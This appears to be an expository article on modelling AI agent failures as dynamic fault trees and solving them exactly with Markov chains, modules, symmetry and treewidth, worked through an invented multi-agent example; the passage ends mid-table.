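# Can dynamic fault trees of AI agent failure be solved exactly?

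## Dynamic fault trees, and how an AI agent would be written as one

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it to look for faults in a missile launch control system. The top event of the tree is the system failure whose probability the analyst wants to know. The basic events, at the bottom, are the failures of single components. The gates in between work like the logic gates of a circuit, and each one determines which combinations of failures below it cause the failure above it.

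A dynamic fault tree has extra gates for systems in which the order of failures matters or a standby takes over from a broken part. Both are true of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calls software tools and often hands work to other models. An engineer could therefore try to write an agent's failures as a dynamic fault tree and calculate how likely a run is to go wrong. It is an open question whether that probability can be calculated exactly.

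### The static gates

An ordinary, or static, fault tree needs only three kinds of gate. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, and an OR gate fails when at least one has. A k-out-of-n gate, or voting gate, fails when at least k of its n inputs have failed.

For two independent events A and B, the AND gate has probability Pr(A) × Pr(B), and the OR gate has probability 1 − (1 − Pr(A)) × (1 − Pr(B)). A two-out-of-three gate over independent events that each have probability p has probability 3p² − 2p³. If A and B are not independent, the second factor in the AND formula becomes Pr(B|A), the probability of B given that A has happened. Someone has to supply this number, and it can be many times larger than Pr(B) when two components share a weakness.

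A static tree has no history. If the same components have failed, the top event has the same status, whichever of them went first.

### The gates that depend on history

According to *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation* (Aslansefat, 2023), Fussell, Aber and Rahl introduced the priority-AND gate in a 1976 paper, and Dugan and colleagues added the other dynamic gates from the early 1990s on.

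A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. Junges, Katoen and colleagues illustrate this in *One Net Fits All* (2018) with a computer that runs on mains power and has a battery behind a switch. If the mains fails while the switch works, the battery takes over. If the switch has already failed, the computer goes down as soon as the mains does. If the mains fails before the switch, the gate becomes fail-safe, meaning it can never fail afterwards.

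A spare gate has one component in use and others in reserve. When the component in use fails, the next working spare replaces it, and the gate fails when no spare is left. Several gates can share a spare, but only one of them can use it at a time. For example, a motorcycle's one spare wheel can replace the front wheel or the back wheel, but not both. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) defines a cold spare as one that cannot fail until it is in use, a hot spare as one that is as likely to fail in reserve as in use, and a warm spare as one that can fail in reserve, but with a different probability than in use.

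A functional dependency has a trigger and one or more dependent components, which all fail when the trigger occurs. Aslansefat's example is a power supply that feeds many components. Each dependent can also fail by itself without affecting the trigger, so its failure time is the earlier of its own and the trigger's. In a probabilistic variant, the trigger makes the dependents fail only with probability p. Ordinary gates can produce the same effect as a functional dependency in a static tree, but no other gates can express it in a dynamic tree, as *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) points out.

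The last gate, the sequence enforcer, allows its inputs to fail only from left to right. A priority-AND gate allows its inputs to fail in any order, but the gate itself fails only if they fail in one particular order.

Junges and colleagues compared the definitions of these gates in the literature and found that they differ on how failures spread through the tree, when triggered failures take effect, and how to resolve ties. These small differences can change the computed reliability a good deal. Suppose that one corrupted file misleads a reviewer and the people whose work she checks at the same instant. The system has failed if the priority-AND gate counts simultaneous failures as being in order, but it can never fail if the gate requires one failure to come strictly before the other.

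### The parts of an agent and the gates they suggest

An agent's base model is a trained language model that only turns text into more text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is the text the model receives at a given step, which in an agent includes the model's own earlier output. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software that builds the context, calls the tools and handles errors. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a program is a harness only if it has a reasoning-action-observation loop, an interface to tools, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. The tools themselves (search engines, databases, a command line) and any other agents involved are outside the harness.

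*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures into ten modes, based on an analysis of failed runs, and these modes are candidates for basic events. Four concern reasoning, such as working from the wrong context or ignoring an instruction. Three concern control flow, such as stopping too early or looping, and three concern action, such as making a malformed tool call. These modes are less separate than the failures of valves and relays in an industrial fault tree. One bad step can cause others, so two modes in one run may be the same failure counted twice.

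The relations between an agent's parts suggest which gates to use. A fallback tool, for example, looks like a spare. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harness that holds a graph of tools with a weight on each link. When a tool fails during a run, the harness sets the weights of its links to infinity, and a shortest-path algorithm picks the route with the lowest total weight through the remaining tools. The language model has no part in the switch, so the switch is about as dependable as the spare gate assumes.

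Switching is less dependable when the model has to notice the fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injected faults into tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The agents tended to treat permanent faults as temporary and retry with slightly different parameters, although one quickly changed its approach. A tree for such an agent would need one more basic event for the failure to switch, much like the switch in the computer with the battery.

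An outage at a model provider looks like a functional dependency, because every agent that reaches its base model through that provider's servers stops at once. If the harness can switch to a second provider, the tree also needs a spare gate. The gate fits only approximately, since it treats a spare as either working or failed, and a working spare model may still answer wrongly after a poor handover. *ContinuityBench* (2026) simulated timeouts, server errors and rate limits in 150 conversations and moved each one to another provider at the turn where the user's question depended on earlier context. The second provider could answer only from the context that reached it.

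A priority-AND gate could model a reviewer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a coding system with three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the software and an evaluator. The evaluator has the same role as the switch. It catches a bad change if it is working when the change arrives, but lets the change through if it has already failed, perhaps because the specification has dropped out of its context. A sequence enforcer has narrower uses, but it naturally fits an agent's memory, because the agent can act on a false note only after something has put the note there.

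No single gate represents the base model or the context. A weakness in a shared base model may raise the failure rates of several agents without making any one of them fail, and the context can carry an early mistake into every later step.

### An example with six basic events

Suppose that three worker agents each write a version of the same software change, and the harness keeps the majority version. A reviewer agent then checks it. The agents depend on a search tool, and a second search tool is in cold standby. The tree is:

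TOP = OR( PRIORITY-AND( R, 2-OUT-OF-3( W1, W2, W3 ) ), SPARE( T1, T2 ) )

The run fails if both search tools fail, or if the reviewer fails and then two of the three workers go wrong.

| Basic event | Failure rate per run | Chance of failing in one run, if in use throughout |
|---|---|---|
| W1, W2, W3: a worker's version is wrong | 0.2 each | 18.1% |
| R: the reviewer no longer catches errors | 0.1 | 9.5% |
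| T1, T2: a search tool fails | 0.05 in use, 0 in reserve | 4.9% |

The rates are invented to make the arithmetic concrete, and nobody has measured them on any agent. The unit of time is one run. Each component's failure time follows an exponential distribution, so a component with rate λ fails by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Its hazard, the rate of failure given that it hasn't failed yet, stays at λ throughout the run.

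The tree is also easier to solve than a realistic model of an agent would be. It assumes that the six components fail independently and that a failed component stays failed. In the tree, the danger is over if two workers fail while the reviewer still works, but a real harness would send the work back, and the second attempt could fail too. Cold standby also suits faults caused by use, such as a malformed query, better than outages, which can strike a search service whether or not anyone is calling it.

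### From the tree to a Markov chain

When the order of failures matters, the static formulas alone can't solve the tree. The usual method is to translate the tree into a continuous-time Markov chain. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a chain stays in each state for an exponentially distributed time and then jumps at random to another state, with the next jump depending only on the present state. Storm, the program described in the paper, accepts dynamic fault trees directly as input.

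In the example, the chain starts in the state where everything works. Each worker fails at rate 0.2, the reviewer at rate 0.1 and the first search tool at rate 0.05. The second tool is cold and adds nothing yet, so the total rate of leaving the state is 0.75. A run therefore has no failures with probability e^(−0.75), about 47%. If there is a failure, the probability that the reviewer fails first is 0.1/0.75, or 13%. Once the reviewer has failed first, two worker failures lead to the top event. If two workers fail before the reviewer, the priority-AND gate can never fail, and only the tools can still cause the top event.

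The whole chain has 19 states, few enough to count by hand. While the priority-AND gate is undecided, the reviewer is either working or failed, and either no worker is wrong or one particular worker is, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 situations. The fail-safe situation is the ninth. Each of the nine can occur with either the first or the second search tool in use, which gives 18 states, and the top event is the 19th.

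The chain can be solved with a matrix Q that holds the jump rates, with the negative of each state's total exit rate on the diagonal. If p(t) is the row vector of state probabilities at time t, then dp/dt = pQ, so p(t) = p(0)e^(Qt). The entry for the top event at t = 1 is 0.65%. The two branches are also simple enough to check separately. The time at which the second worker goes wrong has density 1.2(e^(−0.4t) − e^(−0.6t)). Multiplying this by 1 − e^(−0.1t), the chance that the reviewer has already failed, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 0.53%. The two tools fail one after the other with probability 1 − 1.05e^(−0.05), which is 0.12%. A static tree with AND gates in both places, and both tools running from the start, would have given a total of 1.1%.

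An exact solution calculates the probability of the top event from the tree and its rates, with no sampling error, only rounding. A simulation repeats the run many times with random failures and counts how often the top event occurs. In this example, 10,000 simulated runs would produce about 65 failures, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 12% of the true value.

The exact method is hard to use when the chain is large. With n components that either work or have failed, there are up to 2^n combinations, which is 64 for six components, over a million for 20, and over a billion for 30. If the gates depend on the complete order of failures, the maximum is much higher. Ten components have 1,024 combinations but 9,864,101 possible sequences of failure, counting partial ones. The example has only 19 states, largely because the only fact about the order of the agents' failures that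 affects its gates is whether the reviewer failed before the second worker.

In a fault tree of AI agents, n quickly becomes large. If each of the four agents in the example had the ten failure modes from *Diagnosing with Insights* as separate basic events, the tree would have 42 basic events, including the tools, and up to 2^42 combinations, about 4.4 trillion. In *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization*, a thesis that came out of work on car electronics, Schilling (2018) writes that this growth forces engineers to confine dynamic gates to small parts of the model that are independent of the rest.

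### How far anyone has built such a tree

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dynamic fault tree of a language-model agent and solved it, although there is related work on these agents. Before language models, engineers applied a combined dynamic event and fault tree method to software agents in the design of a proposed NASA satellite swarm.

The nearest example is *More Agents, More Reliable?* by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026). They studied an agent that reads a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page, running three copies of it on three different models and taking a majority vote. They wrote the failure logic by hand and evaluated it as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with a conditional probability for each. If Φ is the probability that at least two copies fail and θ is the probability that the voter fails, the system fails with probability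 θ + (1 − θ)Φ. As a fault tree, this is an OR gate over the voter and a two-out-of-three gate, and both gates are static. The inputs are probabilities of failure per request, not rates over time, and the model does not represent the order of failures.

They found that counting any two failures as a system failure normally overstates the risk, because two wrong copies outvote a right one only if they make the same mistake. This also applies to the three workers in the example. They also found that the network can understate the risk, because it had no event for a lost copy. In 267 usable calls, the vote masked 36 of the 37 failures of single copies. The other one got through after a server error had removed a copy, leaving two that had to agree. Dynamic gates are designed to model such changes of configuration after a failure, although a static tree with an extra event could also have covered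 this case.

Other work has some of the parts. Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, pass calibrated confidence estimates through a network of specialised agents, one of which reviews the others' work. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) calculates an agent's reliability from a Markov chain, but it fits the chain to recorded runs rather than deriving it from a fault tree. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe how classical reliability methods carry over to AI. The methods they list include failure mode analysis, accelerated testing and models of recurrent events, but not fault trees. Other papers apply language models to fault trees of other systems. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests how well models can use 126 such trees to diagnose faults.

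### The question

An exact solver can avoid visiting every state if the tree has the right structure, and four properties help. The tree should split into modules, which are subtrees that share no events or dependencies with the rest, so that the solver can solve each one separately. It should contain exchangeable components, like the three workers, so that the solver can track how many have failed and ignore which. Its dependency graph should have low treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. And what happens next should depend on little of the past, ideally only on which components have failed and the few facts about order that the gates need.

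The example has all four properties by design. Real agents often share a base model, carry their context from step to step and call the same tools. The question is whether failure models of such agents would keep enough of the example's structure to be solved exactly, or whether simulation would be the only option.

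## The structure that exact solvers exploit

### Modules

In the example, the reviewer and the workers share nothing with the search tools, and the two groups meet only at the top OR gate, so each group is a module. *A linear-time algorithm to find modules of fault trees* (Dutuit and Rauzy, 1996) describes how to find every module in time proportional to the size of the tree. The algorithm walks the tree depth-first from left to right, numbering its steps, and passes each gate once on the way down and again on the way back up. A gate is the top of a module if the walk meets none of its descendants before passing the gate on the way down or after passing it on the way up.

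In the example, the walk starts at the top event and reaches the priority-AND gate at step 2. It goes through the reviewer, the voting gate and the workers, then returns to the priority-AND gate at step 9. It reaches the spare gate at step 10 and leaves it at step 13. The walk visits no agent after step 9 and no tool before step 10, so the priority-AND gate and the spare gate are each the top of a module.

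A single shared event can join the two modules. Suppose that one expired login cuts off the first search tool and also stops the reviewer from running tests. The login triggers a functional dependency with the reviewer and the tool as dependents, so it has to count as a descendant of both. The walk then reaches the login at step 4, below the reviewer, and again at step 14, below the tool. The priority-AND gate's interval now runs from step 2 to step 11, which excludes the visit at step 14, and the spare gate's runs from step 12 to step 17, which excludes the visit at step 4. The solver therefore has to treat the whole tree as one module.

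*Data-Driven Inference of Fault Tree Models Exploiting Symmetry and Modularisation* applies the same principle from the bottom up. Its algorithm starts from the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the system to fail. It treats each cut set as a separate group, then merges any groups that share a basic event. For example, the cut set {B, C} would merge the groups {A, B} and {C, D} into one.

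Merging chains takes a lot of computation because the joint chain can have as many states as the product of their sizes, rather than the sum. Gulati and Dugan (1997), in *A Modular Approach for Analyzing Static and Dynamic Fault Trees*, compare three chains of 1,000 states each with a single chain of a billion. Their method sorts the modules into static and dynamic, solves each dynamic module as a Markov chain, and replaces it with a basic event that has the calculated probability, which leaves a static tree.

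Even a static tree can be hard. If no event occurs in two places, the solver can apply the AND and OR formulas gate by gate from the bottom up. With shared events, the inputs to a gate may no longer be independent, and *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) proves that calculating the top event's probability is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every tree. The usual remedy is a binary decision diagram, a graph that asks about one basic event at a time ("has x failed?") and stores each repeated sub-question only once. At each node, the solver uses

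Pr(f) = Pr(x) × Pr(f if x has failed) + (1 − Pr(x)) × Pr(f if x works).

This calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which is often small but depends heavily on the order of the questions.

Gulati and Dugan tried their method on the mission avionics of a planned fighter aircraft, whose processors share pools of spares. The search found seven modules, including two nested inside a larger one. No commercial tool of the time could have solved the whole tree as one chain without truncating it.

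### Modules under a dynamic gate

Replacing a module with a basic event is exact if all the gates above it are static. Whether an OR gate has failed by the end of a run depends only on which of its inputs have failed by then, so a single probability is enough to describe each input. Whether a priority-AND gate has failed also depends on when each input failed. Gulati and Dugan therefore translate a subtree with a dynamic gate at its top into one chain, without splitting it up.

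The voting gate over the three workers shows how large the error can be. It is a module, and it fails during a run with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 8.7% for p = 18.1%. A basic event with a constant rate of 0.0907 has the same failure probability, but replacing the voting gate with it makes the priority-AND gate fail with probability 0.41% instead of the correct 0.53%. The substitute can fail at any time from the start of the run, whereas two workers take a while to fail. The voting gate therefore fails later on average, which leaves the reviewer more time to fail first.

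The hand calculation in the previous section avoided this error by using the full distribution of the time at which the second worker goes wrong. A solver could do the same, but it would then have a semi-Markov chain, in which the chance of the next jump depends on how long the chain has been in its current state. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) left such rules out of their solver in *BDDs Strike Back* because few trees allow them.

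One useful exception is an OR gate over basic events with independent exponential failure times, which can become a single basic event wherever it appears in the tree. This works because the earliest of these times is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of their rates. Giving each of the four agents ten failure modes produced 42 basic events and up to 4.4 trillion combinations. But if any of a worker's ten modes makes its version wrong, and each has a rate of 0.02, the ten modes are exactly equivalent to one event with a rate of 0.2. Combining the reviewer's modes in the same way gives the 42-event tree the same 19-state chain as the six-event tree. The shortcut fails if a mode has a cause shared by two agents, or if an agent's modes have different consequences, such as looping that delays the run and a wrong answer that ruins it.

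Ordinary modules also cause trouble when their failures have different consequences. Gulati and Dugan call a failure covered if the system can recover from it while redundancy remains, and uncovered if it brings the system down at once. When they replaced a module with a basic event and treated all its failures as covered, the risk they calculated for the system was much too low. They fixed this by giving the basic event two probabilities, one for each kind of failure. An agent's search tool would need the same treatment if it sometimes returned an error message, which would let the harness switch to the spare, and sometimes returned plausible but false results.

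### Interchangeable components

The 19-state chain records which worker has gone wrong, although no gate depends on which one it is. If n components have the same failure rate λ and the same place in the tree, a solver only needs to count the failures, which reduces 2^n possible sets of failed components to n + 1 possible counts. Merging the sets loses no accuracy because, with k components failed, the next failure comes at rate (n − k)λ, whichever components they are. For 30 components, this leaves 31 states instead of more than a billion.

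A solver can count failures in this way if the subtrees are identical and connect to the rest of the tree only through a single static gate (Katoen and Stoelinga, 2017, *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*). The three workers meet this condition because they connect only to the voting gate. They would not meet it if they were direct inputs of a priority-AND gate, where the first and third inputs have different roles. Counting also cannot answer questions about a particular component, such as whether worker 2 caused the failure.

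Symmetry can still reduce the number of states when only some components are identical. If worker 1 runs on a weaker model with a higher failure rate, workers 2 and 3 remain interchangeable, and the agents' module has eight states, compared with six for identical workers and ten without any merging. Thirty components in three groups of ten identical components have 11³ = 1,331 combinations of the number failed in each group, but there is no symmetry if all thirty have different failure rates.

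Exchangeable components can be dependent. For example, if each wrong version raised the failure rate of all the remaining workers by the same amount, the number of wrong versions would still determine the next failure rate.

Symmetry reduces the number of states less for a few complicated components than for many simple ones. Because n copies can be rearranged in n! ways, merging can reduce the number of states by at most a factor of n!, which is only six for three workers. If the analyst has to track all ten failure modes of each worker separately because they have different consequences, each worker has 1,024 states, and three workers have about 1.07 billion joint states. Merging would still leave 179 million.

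### Sparse dependence

So far, the components have affected one another only through the gates. If one failure also changes the probability of another, how much computation an exact answer takes depends on the pattern of these influences.

Suppose an agent works through four steps, and each step goes wrong with probability 10% if the previous step was right and 50% if it was wrong (the numbers are invented). The first step goes wrong with probability 0.1, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.156 for the third step and 0.162 for the fourth. Four steps have 16 combinations of right and wrong, but each calculation involves only two steps. A run of 1,000 steps would take 999 such calculations.

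Now suppose step 4 also uses the output of step 1. The calculation has to keep track of whether step 1 failed until it reaches step 4, so it carries four joint probabilities instead of two. If every step uses the outputs of all earlier steps, the calculation has to keep track of all their outcomes, and the number of joint probabilities doubles with each step.

Treewidth puts a number on this. Draw a link between any two events if one influences the other, or if both influence the same third event. Then put the events into overlapping bags and arrange the bags as a tree. Any two linked events must be together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given event must form a connected part of the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. For the four steps:

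- If each step depends only on the previous one, the bags {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} are enough, and the treewidth is 1.
- If step 4 also depends on step 1, the bags {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4} are enough, and the treewidth is 2.
- If every step depends on all earlier ones, only the bag {1, 2, 3, 4} will do, and the treewidth is 3.

A bag with k yes-or-no events needs a table of 2^k entries, one for each combination. The largest bag has w + 1 events, where w is the treewidth, so the work for n events is roughly n × 2^(w+1). With 20 steps, the largest table has four entries if each step depends only on the previous one, and over a million if each depends on all the earlier ones.

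An event that influences all the others raises the treewidth by at most one, because it can go into every bag. One condition that affects the whole run therefore makes exact solving only a little harder, while links between many distant steps can make it much harder.

If a Bayesian network's treewidth stays below a fixed bound, the running time of exact inference grows in proportion to the network's size. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) prove in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can be efficient unless their treewidth is small. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. A particular network with large treewidth can still be easy to solve for another reason. For example, thirty interchangeable components under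 one voting gate all end up in the same bag, but a solver that counts failures needs only 31 states.

The exact treewidth of a large graph can be hard to find, but any valid arrangement of bags gives an upper limit, and a solver needs only a low upper limit. *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) therefore advises estimating the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer. *Faster Algorithms for Quantitative Analysis of Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies treewidth to Markov chains themselves, presenting algorithms that solve a chain in linear time if its graph has small treewidth. These algorithms are of limited use for fault trees, because a solver has to build the chain first, and Katoen and Stoelinga report that building it takes nearly all the time.

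### Short memory

Ten components can fail in 9,864,101 different sequences, counting partial ones, but the gates may depend on very little of the information in a sequence. For a priority-AND gate with ten inputs, only the number of failures matters as long as they occur in the right order. After one failure out of order, the gate can never fail, and the state of its inputs no longer matters. The chain therefore needs 12 states, one for each count from 0 to 10 and one for the gate that can no longer fail.

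*Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (Volk, Junges and Katoen, 2016) describes how a solver finds such savings automatically. Each event or gate is operational, failed, fail-safe or "don't care". After each failure, the solver goes up the tree and works out which gates have failed or become fail-safe. It then goes back down and marks a node as "don't care" if all the gates directly above it have failed or become fail-safe. The solver then merges states that differ only in their "don't care" parts.

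In the example, a full record of the agents has 20 situations. The reviewer may be working or not, any set of workers may be wrong, and if the reviewer and at least two workers have failed, the record must also show which came first. Pruning reduces the 20 situations to 10, and for the whole tree, including the tools, it reduces 60 to 19.

Pruning works well when failures quickly determine the outcome. It helps less with latent faults, which cause no harm until another failure exposes them. The failed reviewer in the example is a latent fault because nobody notices it until the workers go wrong. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* found that the state space stayed small even for trees with hundreds of elements, but that latent faults made it larger. Pruning also helps less when several gates depend on different orders of the same events, because the solver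 has to track more of the sequence.

The state of a Markov chain also has to include a component's age in some form if the component's hazard changes with age. With a constant hazard, age doesn't affect the chance of failure. One remedy for a changing hazard is to model the component as passing through a series of exponential phases before it fails. But a component with five phases has six states instead of two, so ten such components have about 60 million combinations instead of 1,024.

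*Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (2024) works with the non-exponential distributions directly. One of its test cases is a repairable dynamic fault tree of a power supply with a battery and two diesel generators. The running time rose sharply when the exact analysis expanded event sequences beyond a depth of 12, so the method combines a shallower expansion with simulation.

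### The example solved

The example splits into two modules. The agents' module has ten states, or six after merging the identical workers. At first, the reviewer fails at rate 0.1 and some worker goes wrong at rate 0.6. After one worker has gone wrong, the next does so at rate 0.4. After one run, the probabilities are:

| State of the agents' module | Formula at t = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
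| Reviewer working, no worker wrong | e^(−0.7) | 49.66% |
| Reviewer working, one worker wrong | 3(e^(−0.5) − e^(−0.7)) | 32.98% |
| Reviewer failed, no worker wrong | e^(−0.6) − e^(−0.7) | 5.22% |
| Reviewer failed, one worker wrong | 3(e^(−0.4) − e^(−0.5) − e^(−0.6) + e^(−0.7)) | 3.47% |
| Two workers wrong before the reviewer failed | 1.2 × [(1 − e^(−0.5))/0.5 − (1 − e^(−0.7))/0.7] | 8.13% |
| Two workers wrong after the reviewer failed | see below | 0.53% |

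The module can fail only from the state in which the reviewer has failed and one worker is wrong, and it does so at rate 0.4. Its probability of failure is therefore 0.4 times the integral of that state's probability from 0 to 1:

0.4 × 3 × (0.82420 − 0.78694 − 0.75198 + 0.71916) = 1.2 × 0.00444 = 0.00533

Each number in the brackets has the form (1 − e^(−a))/a, with a = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. As a check, the last two rows of the table, which cover every run in which at least two workers go wrong, add up to 8.7%, which matches the static formula 3p² − 2p³.

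The tools' module has three states: the first tool is in use, the second tool is in use, or both have failed. The probability that both have failed is 1 − 1.05e^(−0.05) = 0.00121.

The solver now replaces each module with a basic event, which leaves an OR gate with two inputs. The binary decision diagram asks whether the agents' module has failed and, if it hasn't, whether the tools' module has. The top event has probability

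0.00533 + (1 − 0.00533) × 0.00121 = 0.00654,

or 0.65%, as before. The solver has built two chains with nine states between them. The multiplication in the last line is correct only because the two modules fail independently.

### How large a tree solvers can handle

Volk and colleagues measured what each technique contributes by itself. They took one tree from each of four benchmark sets and timed the calculation of its reliability, in seconds:

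| Tree | No reduction | Symmetry only | Pruning only | Modules only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example computer from a NASA handbook | 30.3 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiprocessor system | 337.8 | 46.0 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Railway crossing | 53.6 | 0.1 | 53.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sensor filter | 22.1 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Splitting the tree into modules helped most in three of the four cases. Exploiting symmetry helped most for the railway crossing, where pruning had almost no effect. With all techniques enabled, their solver calculated the reliability of all 164 trees in the benchmark collection in about 29 seconds in total. The best earlier tool, DFTCalc, solved 145 of them in about 26 hours. A later version of the work, *Fast Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis by Model Checking Techniques* (2018), added a faster approximation that builds only part of the chain and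 bounds the answer.

This solver could split a tree only directly below the top event. Basgöze and colleagues removed that restriction in 2022 by returning to Gulati and Dugan's method. They used Markov chains for dynamic modules anywhere in the tree and a binary decision diagram for the rest. Their method solved nearly all of 124 test trees within a second each on a desktop computer. On one set of 40 trees, it took at most 0.1 seconds, while the older solver took up to 100 seconds because it had to turn each tree into a single Markov chain.

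These results are weaker evidence about trees with many dependencies than they appear to be. The 40 trees were originally static, with up to about 1,570 basic events. The researchers replaced one basic event in each with a small dynamic tree, so each had only three dynamic gates, all in their own module. They also adapted eight trees of railway stations to contain modules, and removed irrelevant functional dependencies from eight trees of vehicle guidance systems. The other 68 trees came from a public collection and had at most 87 basic events. Basgöze and colleagues name large dynamic modules as the remaining obstacle, because splitting a tree helps little when it contains them.

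A solver can't calculate the mean time to failure module by module, because the expected failure time of a system doesn't follow from the expected failure times of its parts. Volk and colleagues therefore had to rely on symmetry and pruning to calculate it for the same 164 trees. They solved 157, and the other seven exceeded the limit of one hour or 8 GB of memory. The four trees in the table took between 0.07 and 0.61 seconds. An exact solution can thus still be possible without modules for trees of this size, as long as the other kinds of structure remain.

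Simplifying the tree before building the chain can help further. Katoen and Stoelinga report on a set of 29 rewriting rules, such as combining two stacked OR gates into one. With these rules, DFTCalc could solve 174 of 183 benchmark trees, up from 125. In *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving and Model Checking* (2017), Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify that five simplified trees were equivalent to the originals. On the simplified trees, Storm needed up to six times fewer states and ran up to 133,000 times faster.

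Recent work still relies on the same methods. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) used Storm's combination of modules and binary decision diagrams on 125 random static trees with an average of 239 nodes, generally taking less than three seconds per tree. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents a toolchain that translates trees combining component faults and cyberattacks into dynamic fault trees, which a program such as Storm can solve as Markov chains.

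The size of the chain therefore remains the limit. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compares how several programs build state spaces for 204 benchmark models of many kinds. It notes that programs that store states one by one need memory in proportion to the number of states. Adding ten components that a solver can't split off, merge or prune can multiply that memory by 1,024.

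## The case that agent failure models can be solved exactly

The main argument that these models can be solved exactly is that the engineers who build an agent decide how its parts connect, so they have some control over the size of its Markov chain. Nobody appears to have made this argument for dynamic fault trees of agents. The nearest available evidence is that several groups have fitted small Markov chains to agents' behaviour and solved them exactly.

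### Designing an agent to be solvable

A harness can start each subagent (an agent that does part of another agent's task) in a fresh context, with its own tools and its own login. In the example with six basic events, one expired login joined the reviewer's module to the search tools' module. If the reviewer and the tool have separate logins, each login failure affects only one module. The solver can then merge each login failure with the reviewer's or the tool's own failure, which again leaves two chains with nine states in total.

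A typed interface can limit what passes between subagents, because the harness accepts only output in a fixed format, such as a file and a verdict of "pass" or "fail". Suppose five subagents work one after another, each with ten failure modes and therefore up to 1,024 internal states. A single chain that tracked all of them would need up to 1,024⁵ states, about a quadrillion. But if each subagent affects the next only through whether its result is right, wrong or missing, the solver needs one chain for the first subagent and three for each of the others, one per possible input. Those 13 chains have at most 13 × 1,024 = 13,312 states in total.

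The assumption that only the kind of result matters is weak, because a format restricts the form of an answer but not its truth, and two wrong answers of the same form can lead to different failures later. The analyst can add more kinds of result, and the number of states grows slowly. With 100 kinds, the five subagents need about 411,000 states, which is still manageable. A free-text report is harder to summarise, because any detail in it may influence the next subagent.

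Using copies of one agent also reduces the number of states to solve. Twenty workers that can each be in one of four conditions have 4²⁰ joint states, about 1.1 trillion, but counting only how many workers are in each condition reduces these to 1,771. This works even if the workers share a base model, since exchangeable components need not be independent. If the workers have different tasks, it works only when the tasks are equally hard and the rest of the system uses their results in the same way.

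Designers can even build an agent whose choices don't depend on its past. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model chooses actions in a known Markov decision process, where the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. The model receives only the current state and always chooses the same action in it, so the model and environment together form a Markov chain, and Storm can calculate the exact probability that the chain satisfies a given property. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC builds such chains for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The tool starts from the initial state, uses the policy to choose an action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states to which that action can lead.

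Few working agents are like this. They usually need their context to do the job, and nobody has a complete probabilistic model of a large codebase or the web. For most working agents, the optimistic view depends on finding a coarse summary of behaviour that is close enough to a Markov chain.

### A small chain fitted to recorded runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a method for finding such a summary. The method describes each step of a recorded run by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry". Success and failure are two more states, and a run that enters either one stays there. The chain moves in discrete steps, unlike a chain built from a dynamic fault tree, which runs in continuous time.

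The transition probabilities come from counting steps in the recorded runs. If c steps started from a given state and n of them led to a particular next state, the estimated probability of that transition is (n + 1)/(c + m + 2), where m is the number of states other than success and failure. Adding one to each count keeps transitions that never occurred in the data from getting a probability of zero.

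Let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving between the m intermediate states, and let the column vector r hold the probability of going directly from each of them to success. A run that starts in state s succeeds within d steps with probability

R(d) = e(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1))r = e(I − Q^d)(I − Q)^(−1)r,

where I is the identity matrix and e is a row vector with a 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere. Each term eQ^t r is the probability that the run spends t steps in intermediate states and then succeeds on the next one. As d grows, Q^d shrinks to zero, which leaves the probability of ever succeeding.

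For a small example with invented numbers, suppose that an agent is either making progress or stuck:

| Current state | Next: progress | Next: stuck | Next: success | Next: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
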